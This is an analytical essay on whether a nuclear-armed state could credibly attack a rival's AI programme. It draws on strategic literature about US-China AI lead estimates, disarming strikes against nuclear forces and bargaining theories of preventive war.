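# Could a Nuclear-Armed State Credibly Attack a Rival to Stop Its AI Programme?

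## Who would attack whom, and why the question arose

In a preventive attack on an AI programme, one state attacks another's laboratories, data centres, computer chips or researchers to stop a future shift of power. The hard case arises when one nuclear-armed state learns that another may soon have artificial general intelligence. It can try to catch up, steal the technology, bargain or wait. It can also attack the rival's AI programme while there is still time, and accept some risk of nuclear war. The question is whether it would attack, and whether the rival would believe a threat to do so.

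Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all of them. Writers define AGI more or less strictly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires a system to do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also requires that the system can improve itself without human help. He does not expect such a system before the 2030s. Most of the strategic worry depends on self-improvement.

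In nuclear strategy, deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing it that the act would fail or bring unacceptable consequences. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. The United States and China each have nuclear forces that the other cannot count on destroying, so each has to assume that a war could end with the loss of its cities.

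### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Strategists call an attack "pre-emptive" only if it is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent, so that it expects war whoever starts it. In everyday speech the word covers any attack made first. A preventive attack is made when no enemy attack is imminent, and perhaps none will ever come, because the attacker would rather fight, or at least strike, now than face a much stronger opponent later.

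By this test almost any strike on an AI programme is preventive, however urgent it feels to the people ordering it. A training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model) is not an attack on anyone. Even a state that finished AGI tomorrow would still have to design weapons with it, build them, deploy them and then decide to use them. Mueller assumes that more than a few years would pass between the arrival of AGI and its wide use in major economies and militaries. A state may well have little time left to stop a rival's programme, but that does not mean the rival is about to attack.

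True pre-emption is possible in marginal cases. If a state had good evidence that its opponent could now use AI to help destroy its nuclear forces, and was preparing to do so, a first strike would be pre-emptive. It would probably target the opponent's forces and command posts, since destroying data centres would come too late. A state that saw an enemy readying missiles against its data centres could also pre-empt by striking the missiles. Even careful analysts sometimes blur pre-emption and prevention. Under the heading "protect and preempt", Mueller includes striking an adversary's offensive capabilities before the adversary has developed them, which is preventive in the strict sense.

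The distinction matters for credibility because a government that expects an attack tomorrow gives up little by striking today, so its threat to strike is easy to believe. A preventive attacker gives up peace to avert a danger it only predicts. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they add that either might risk war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if the other would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

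Mueller's definition of "attack", which he acknowledges is loose, includes missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats, so long as they go beyond the normal tools of peaceful competition. The victim's response will depend partly on how violent the act is and how easily the victim can tell who did it.

### From behind and from ahead

In an attack from behind, the state that trails in AI attacks the leader before the lead becomes decisive. In an attack from ahead, the leader attacks a challenger that is about to catch up, to preserve its advantage. Either country could attack from either position, so there are four cases.

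The United States is now ahead, so an attack by the trailing state would come from China. American writers discuss this case most, but China may not want to attack. Mueller points out that Beijing could follow a "fast follower" strategy, letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting to put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and wield an AGI built by a private American company. In either case, espionage serves China better than sabotage, because sabotage would damage the work China is trying to copy.

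The roles could reverse. If China took the lead, the United States would have to decide whether to attack while trailing, and it has left itself less room to accept second place. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this would find it hard to settle for being a fast follower. Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled than America's, so Washington could not rely much on the Chinese government failing to gain control of its companies' work.

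An attack from ahead could also come from either country. An American government that had AGI, or nearly had it, might strike a Chinese programme that was months from matching it, and a Chinese government in that position might strike American laboratories. A trailing state would attack because it feared subjection, whereas a leader would fear losing a superiority that it could perhaps live without. The leader could also keep developing its own AI to stay ahead, an option the trailing state lacks.

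Much of the calculation is still the same in both cases. Mueller observes that an AI race leads to war only if leaders acquire a motive for using force and deterrence fails, meaning that they judge force a good idea despite its risks. Who attacks whom mainly affects the motive. To decide whether force is a good idea, any attacker has to consider whether it can find and damage enough of the other's programme to matter, how long the damage would last, and whether the victim would retaliate, as a last resort with nuclear weapons. It would also have to decide with poor information. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and assessments of what it can do are often far off.

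### Why a lead in AI alarms other states

Rich and technically advanced states lead others in many fields, and nobody proposes attacking them for it. AI is thought to be different because it may speed up its own development. AI systems already write much of the code that engineers use to build the next ones. If they also came to do most of the research, each generation would help produce a better one sooner. Rendall and colleagues describe the same loop in hardware, where better AI designs better chips and helps make more of them. A runaway version of this process is usually called an "intelligence explosion".

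Suppose that AI takes over AI research in the leading state, and that progress there runs at ten times the present pace. By the time a rival six months behind reaches the same point, the leader will have made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. The rival will still be six months behind, but the gap in capability will be ten times what it was. The factor of ten is in line with a forecast that Rendall and colleagues quote from the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies and states keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down.

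In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation more than as a new weapon, so a state that had it alone might surprise its rivals with one weapon after another. They argue that the mere pursuit of such a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". They expect states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

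The premise is open to serious doubt. Research may run into limits that more AI researchers cannot remove. Clever designs must still be procured and manufactured, and spies may pass the leader's discoveries to other countries before the leader can benefit from them. James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, denies that AGI would end the great powers' mutual nuclear vulnerability. But a state can start a war over a danger that does not exist, and Mueller seems right that what decision-makers believe about the rate of progress matters more for deterrence than the true rate.

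Their beliefs have been changing, at least in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It is much less clear whether China is also racing to build it. Rendall and colleagues see no sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and firms associated with the United States.

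### How large the lead is

Analysts usually measure the gap between the two countries in months, by taking the best Chinese model and finding how long ago an American model was equally good. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

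The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), reached a similar figure by a similar method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty. In its statistical model, the probability of solving a task rises with capability minus difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds on any given task were more than ten times higher.

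DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 tied at 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI has a stake in the result, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the scores.

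The same problem came back in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the best American ones at front-end coding, and Axios treated this as decisive in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis by the commentator scaling01, estimated a lag of about one and a half months on an index weighted towards everyday coding and office tasks, but between 4.4 and 5.3 months on a provisional score for Epoch's broader index. The American lead had clearly survived in hacking, which is closer to what a rival's generals would care about. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

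Percentages also mislead, because a difference in score is not a length of time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart and therefore near parity. But where the best models score close together near the top of a test, a few points can represent many months of work.

By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3 had earlier come close. Part of that change reflects a revision of the index. The article also cited an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, and a possible lag of nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting advanced chips and American companies make it harder to train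 other models on their models' outputs.

All these figures are based on public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead. It also estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not keep learning from American models and methods. This is another reason to doubt that China would attack while it is behind, since a successful attack on the American frontier would cut off a source of its own progress. The United States also has about sixteen times as many chips on which to run its models, an advantage that a lag in months does not measure.

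The lead, then, is a matter of months on every broad measure. Even a lead of months is significant. scaling01 estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a six-month lead means handling tasks nearly three times as long. But the lead is short enough for the trailing state to hope to close it by ordinary means, and for the leader to worry that it will. Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be decisive. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to feel safe slowing down, and getting no clear answer from any of them.

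## What a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state would require

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term in the AI debate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The definition doesn't specify how long the advantage must last, or whether a state has it if a rival that could not win a war could still destroy that state's cities.

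*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes a fuller definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. By this definition, a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. A country that led the world in chips, drones and hacking would not have this advantage if a nuclear-armed rival could still refuse it something important. Nor would a country that could disarm its rival this year but not next, unless it acted this year.

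Patell and Guest add that, against a nuclear power, the leader would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation (the damage in each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) below an unacceptably disastrous level. The leader could reduce this harm by destroying more of the rival's weapons on the ground or at sea, stopping the order to launch, or shooting down missiles in flight. Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to reduce it enough.

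Strategists have never agreed on how much harm a state could bear, which is a political question. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the dispute in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. The opposing view, called damage limitation, has long been US government policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think it is worth a great deal of effort to reduce the loss. Whether AI could ever produce a decisive advantage depends partly on which view is right.

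### Dominance below the nuclear level

A state could be far stronger than all its rivals and still not reach this threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can project power widely and subdue adversaries but nuclear deterrence still works. Their examples of weapons that could provide it include a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly", by contrast, would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the mercy of the state that held it. That would require something like the ability to find submarines anywhere in the ocean, or a missile defence that could stop any retaliatory strike.

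A subnuclear attack could still provoke nuclear retaliation. A cyberattack that shut down a country's power, water and banks, for example, might kill enough people to do so. A state therefore could not freely use its strongest subnuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival unless it also had a nuclear monopoly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to deliver the monopoly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. According to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), he thinks superintelligent systems would find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors, then disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are not convinced,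 because nuclear weapons are primitive by today's standards and nobody can hack a warhead that has no network connection.

Arguments about superintelligence are hard to settle because one side can always postulate a cleverer machine. James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, suggests asking what such a machine could not do. It could not break the laws of physics. It could not know which of two lines of attack a general had chosen by a private coin toss before the order went out, because it would lack the information. It also could not predict exactly how a complex, one-off event such as a war would unfold. These limits are loose, but they matter here because a disarming attack would be such an event.

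### The forces an attacker would have to defeat

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, Russia about 4,300 and China at least 600. The United States and Russia each had over 1,700 of these on missiles or at bomber bases, while China kept nearly all of its warheads in storage. The United States has 14 submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, Russia has about a dozen and China has six. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that all three states are seeking to increase their deployed strategic arsenals.

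The three countries also protect their weapons differently. The United States relies on submarines, missiles in hardened silos and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and disperse. The United States would face the smallest of the three arsenals if it tried to disarm China, but it would have to find the trucks. To disarm the United States, China would have to find a submarine fleet that is larger than its own and has direct access to two oceans.

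A decisive advantage means power over all rivals, so an American leader would have to neutralise Russia's arsenal as well as China's. A Chinese leader would have to reckon with the arsenals of Russia and of America's nuclear-armed allies, Britain and France, as well as America's own.

### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months, seawater blocks radar, and the ocean distorts sound as it travels. Winter-Levy points out that nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and find every submarine at the same moment, because even one that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads.

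AI might help an attacker find submarines by combining many signals that are too weak to use alone, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the magnetic field and traces on the ocean's surface. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues this in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He imagines large constellations of satellites carrying radar, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and lasers, which can detect even a stationary submarine in clear weather. Because satellites would reveal a submarine's position only for a while, he thinks an attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine.

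Little of this exists yet. Pimpale reports that the United States will launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short ranges, so monitoring even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. The defender could jam sensors, or fool them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could keep their submarines close to home and guard them with their own sensor networks. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that a country worried about transparent oceans could put its submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least another 20 years.

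A temporary breakthrough has happened before. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale even claims that the Americans could detect and track almost all of the Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy accepts that this period existed but denies that it ever made a disarming attack possible. Either way, the Soviet Union was slow to notice and adapt, which supports Pimpale's case better than any forecast about satellites.

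### Mobile launchers

AI looks better suited to finding truck-mounted missile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are many public photographs of them. Software trained to recognise the launchers could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search. In most unclassified models, the attacker then bombards the remaining area with nuclear weapons, so a smaller area would also require fewer warheads.

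The countermeasures are cheap and mostly low-tech, and none of them requires a frontier AI model. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting, building decoys, and moving the launchers in short bursts at night or under cloud. In a crisis the defender could also attack satellites to create gaps in their coverage, though this would be provocative. Driving the launchers faster would enlarge the area an attacker had to hit, though it would also cause more accidents.

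These measures only help once the launchers have left their bases. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep them in garrisons at known locations in peacetime, and therefore thinks an attack without warning is the most feasible kind. Most of the target's submarines would also be in port. But this is also the kind of attack that a target could most easily make harder. If Beijing believed that an American breakthrough was near, it could send more launchers and submarines out on patrol long before it could counter American AI.

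### Missile defence

The attacker's first strike would not have to destroy every missile if it could shoot down those that survived. Pimpale says that missile defence "makes the whole scheme viable". It is also where present technology falls furthest short. He says the current American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target.

That provides little protection. If the defender fires four interceptors at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor independently has a 45% chance of missing, a warhead has about a 4% chance (0.45⁴) of getting through. The system could engage only 11 warheads before it ran out of interceptors, so any further warheads would face no defence. If the attacker used no decoys, the system would stop all 11 about 63% of the time.

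AI could help to predict missile trajectories, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Winter-Levy stresses how far the attacker's costs would have to fall. He says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop a North Korean attack but not a Russian one. The other side can respond with more missiles, manoeuvring missiles, or decoys that usually cost much less than the interceptors they use up. It can also corrupt the data the defending AI learns from by making its missiles behave misleadingly in tests it knows others are watching.

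Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's country and leave them there. He points out that smugglers bring in huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

### Command and warning systems

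A state might also prevent retaliation by cutting the links between leaders and weapons. Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess from outside. Winter-Levy thinks these command networks almost certainly contain vulnerabilities. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 and its American competitors suggested that AI systems are already good at finding software flaws, but defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws first.

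Pimpale expects AI-assisted attacks to confuse a warning system, slow it down or make officials doubt what it shows. He thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack the system outright. A delay of minutes matters because a country that detects an attack may launch its own missiles before the first warheads land. He estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the situation and order a counterstrike.

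Delaying a rival's retaliation would not disarm it, however. Fearon expects that disabling communications would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. American nuclear command alone has more than 150 systems, many of which duplicate others, and some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. States have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically. A state that feared AI could extend such arrangements, though Goldstein and Salib warn that this would raise the risk of an accidental or rogue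 launch.

### The arithmetic of a disarming attack

Suppose a country has *n* launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that the attacker destroys all of them is *qⁿ*, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (*q*) | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number surviving out of 100 | Chance of destroying all 300 |
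|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 10 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 | 74% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 0.01 | 97% |

An attacker that expects to destroy 99 launchers out of every 100 will fail to disarm a country with 100 launchers nearly two times in three. To be 99% sure of success, its chance of missing any given launcher must be no more than one in ten thousand. Adding launchers helps the defender even if the new ones are no better hidden than the old ones.

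A supporter of damage limitation could argue that at *q* = 0.99 there is a 92% chance that no more than two of the 100 launchers survive, and that a modest missile defence might stop the missiles they fire. But some launchers are harder to find or more dangerous than others. If the rival also has three submarines at sea, each of which the attacker finds and sinks with probability 0.9, the chance of destroying everything falls from 37% to 27%. Even if the attacker were certain to destroy all 100 launchers on land, that chance would be only 73%, because at least one submarine would escape more than a quarter of the time.

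This calculation assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently, which is unrealistic. Launchers that share a weakness, such as the same faulty communications software, will tend to survive or fail together. In the extreme case, an attack that exploits the weakness has a 99% chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 1% chance of destroying none. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 37% to 99%. The average number of survivors is still one, but only because there is a 1% chance that the entire force survives and retaliates.

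Dependence can also work against the attacker. If destroying one launcher alerts the crews of the others to move or fire, the attacker is less likely to destroy the next. At the opposite extreme, the attacker always destroys 99 of 100 launchers and misses one at random. Its chance of destroying any particular launcher is still 99%, but its chance of destroying all 100 is zero.

An attacker would probably worry most about an overlooked flaw in its own method that affected many launchers at once. Suppose it estimates *q* at 0.999, but there is a 10% chance that the defender's decoys have fooled its software and only half the launchers are where it thinks they are. Its chance of complete success falls only from 90% to 81%, but the average number of surviving launchers rises from 0.1 to about five, which increases the expected retaliation fiftyfold.

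No rehearsal could rule out such an error. A navy can learn something about *q* by trailing one submarine in peacetime, but to learn how failures would combine, it would have to try the whole attack at once against an opponent doing its best to survive. Fearon therefore cannot see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the probability of success for an attack that has thousands of uncertain steps and cannot be tested.

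### Where the two sides disagree

Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming attack against well-prepared forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani largely agree. Pimpale agrees that such an attack is nearly impossible today, but thinks AI could make it feasible by the mid-2030s. In his view, high costs have protected nuclear forces much more than physical limits have. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork for satellites and missiles, an attacker could afford to build systems on a scale nobody has attempted.

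He puts this in terms of the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side that builds missiles has the advantage. If only one side has advanced AI and the cost of its interceptors falls to $100,000, the advantage passes to the defence, and a state with a good defence can risk a first strike.

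The example assumes a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale's own forecast for military hardware is a fall of about tenfold, which would cut the price of the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million. At best, that would match the price of the missile, before counting decoys. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the savings would have to come from production. Pimpale expects these to be large because engineers' time accounts for much of the price of components. For example, a device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. He may be right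 about such components, but automating office work does not reduce the cost of a factory, a launch site or a tonne of propellant.

The other point of dispute is whether the target could protect its weapons in the time the attacker needs to prepare. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would still need two to five years to build the systems for a disarming attack. The target would spend those years building countermeasures, but he argues that the attacker would have the advantage because better AI would let it answer each one faster than the target could devise another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the target has the easier task, because it only has to preserve some doubt about whether the attack would work, and it can often do so with netting, decoys and more trucks.

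They do take seriously the possibility that AI might advance faster than the target can adapt, leaving periods in which its second strike is vulnerable. Winter-Levy worries most about an improvement that nobody else can see, such as software that suddenly extracts far more from intelligence the United States already collects. A rival would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit but might miss a better way of analysing old satellite images.

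The distinction weakens Pimpale's case. AI might quietly and suddenly improve the search for mobile launchers, and perhaps for submarines. But his scheme also depends on missile defence, which would take years to build where the target could see it. A leader that attacked as soon as it found the weapons would have almost no protection against those it had missed, while waiting for its defences would give the target time to move the weapons and build more. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise some weapons in orbit as a harmless project such as a space data centre, but concedes that espionage could expose the plan.

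His stronger reply is that the leader might never need to attack. It could build its systems openly and let the rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. He also expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make the threat more believable. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk the country by trusting an AI system to have located all of China's weapons. They also note that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it. The precedent is only partly reassuring, since American leaders then did not expect the Soviet Union to acquire a superintelligence.

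The present evidence favours the argument of Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani. A lead of months is too short for a project that would take years, especially when the target can see much of the work and respond cheaply. Their conclusion would be much less secure if the lead grew to several years, or if the target was as slow to react as the Soviet navy once was.

### What a leader short of the threshold can do

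A state that led in AI would still be formidable without a decisive advantage. Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI superpower to win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers by convention don't use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It might start more of these wars because it would expect to win. Fearon thinks it could also take or defend territory that a nuclear opponent did not regard as vital. He compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he doubts that AI would favour conquest in general once more than one state had it, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit.

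The leading state could not safely invade its nuclear rival or overthrow its government. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet have had little success in coercing it on anything it cares about. If AGI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea's missiles would be just as dangerous. He describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

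Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares a contest between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more. AI would make the leading state stronger but would not make it care more about the outcome.

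Whether a state that fell behind in AI could still deter its rival therefore depends largely on what is at stake. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Taiwan is a less clear case. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island, but he also lists Taiwan with Berlin and Cuba among the issues over which nuclear powers might care enough to risk nuclear war.

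## When a preventive attack would be worth its risks

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that understand their situation should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting would. Even a state that expects to gain more from a war than it loses would do better to get the same result without one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the fact that wars still happen as the central puzzle about war. An explanation of an attack on an AI programme therefore has to show both that a government would find the attack attractive and why it could not get a better deal by negotiating.

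### How a shift of power can cause a war

Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and that each side would suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting. The stronger state can expect 50 from war and the weaker state 30. Any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 would leave both better off than war. The losses from fighting create this range, so a more destructive war widens it.

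Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states may still fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. He traces preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its greater power later, because the promise might save it from attack now. But nobody can enforce the promise, and once the state is stronger it will have an incentive to demand more.

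In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but does not think it produced the war by itself.

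*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how large the shift has to be. Suppose the declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only 20% from next year on, and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If it fights now, it can expect 45% of the prize. If it waits, the rising state will expect 72% from fighting and accept no less in peace, which leaves the declining state with 28%. Even if the rising state handed over everything this year, that would not make up for the declining state's permanent loss.

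If both states care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is that the drop in the declining state's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, is larger than the fraction that a war would destroy. In the example, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is well above 0.1, so the declining state attacks. The drop has to be fast as well as large. If it took place evenly over ten years, each year's figure would be only 0.027, and the rising state could keep the peace with a series of concessions.

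Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts of economic power "exceedingly rare". An intelligence explosion would be an exception, and it would make promises harder to believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and military partners, but that nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a state would gain this advantage if it were the only one to develop superintelligence. This personal estimate looks high given how hard it would be to neutralise a large nuclear arsenal.

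Nuclear weapons change the calculation in two ways. The first follows from Powell's condition. If a war would destroy half of the prize or more, the condition can never hold, because even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would be too small to meet it. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than half of anything the United States and China could dispute, so no rational government would choose certain nuclear war to prevent a shift of power. But an attack on an AI programme would only risk nuclear war, so it matters how likely that war would be.

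Nuclear weapons may also make the shift in power smaller. Fearon observes that if the declining state could commit itself to fight next year rather than give in, its bargaining position would not get worse, and it would have no need to fight this year. A nuclear arsenal comes close to such a commitment when a state's survival is at stake, though not on lesser issues. The leader's AI might therefore shift power very little on survival, the one issue that would justify risking nuclear war.

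Fearon also writes that a rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. European states that gained territory in the age of balance-of-power politics sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. The leader in AI could similarly share chips, models or income, though it would have to share enough to reduce its own power. The LessWrong essay suggests more speculative remedies, such as AI lie detectors that would show whether leaders meant to honour a treaty, or a superintelligence built to refuse to help its own government subjugate others.

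According to Powell, a state may also fight because deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying once to remove the threat. A leader in AI could see its own position this way if it had to outspend a challenger every year just to stay a few months ahead. But an attack would have to end that expense. If the challenger rebuilt its laboratories, with a new grievance and a larger military budget, the leader would have to spend even more.

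### When the rival cannot see the shift coming

In the simplest versions of these models, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy grows faster than another. But states usually choose whether to build weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if a rival can see perfectly whether a state is investing in a large and rapid shift of power, the rival can threaten to attack as soon as the investment begins. The state expects the attack, so it doesn't invest, and there is no war.

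The result changes when the state can invest in secret, because it may hope to gain its new power before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a secret programme exists. Uncertainty can therefore cause a preventive war even against a state that has decided not to invest.

AI falls somewhere between these cases. As the LessWrong essay notes, satellite images help analysts estimate the capacity of data centres, but it is much harder to tell remotely which algorithms they run. A government that had stopped short of AGI would find it difficult to prove that it had stopped.

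The peaceful case also depends on the threat of attack being credible, and that is in doubt when the target is a nuclear-armed state. If the leader thinks its rival would never dare to attack, it can build AGI openly. That would also avoid war, but deterrence would have failed to stop the shift of power. Perfect transparency prevents a bid for AGI only if the rival would find an attack worth its risks.

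Better information could even make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain, which went to war in 1939 after growing more confident that it faced an enemy whose demands it was unwilling to meet. A state that learned for certain that its rival was months from a decisive advantage might also go to war.

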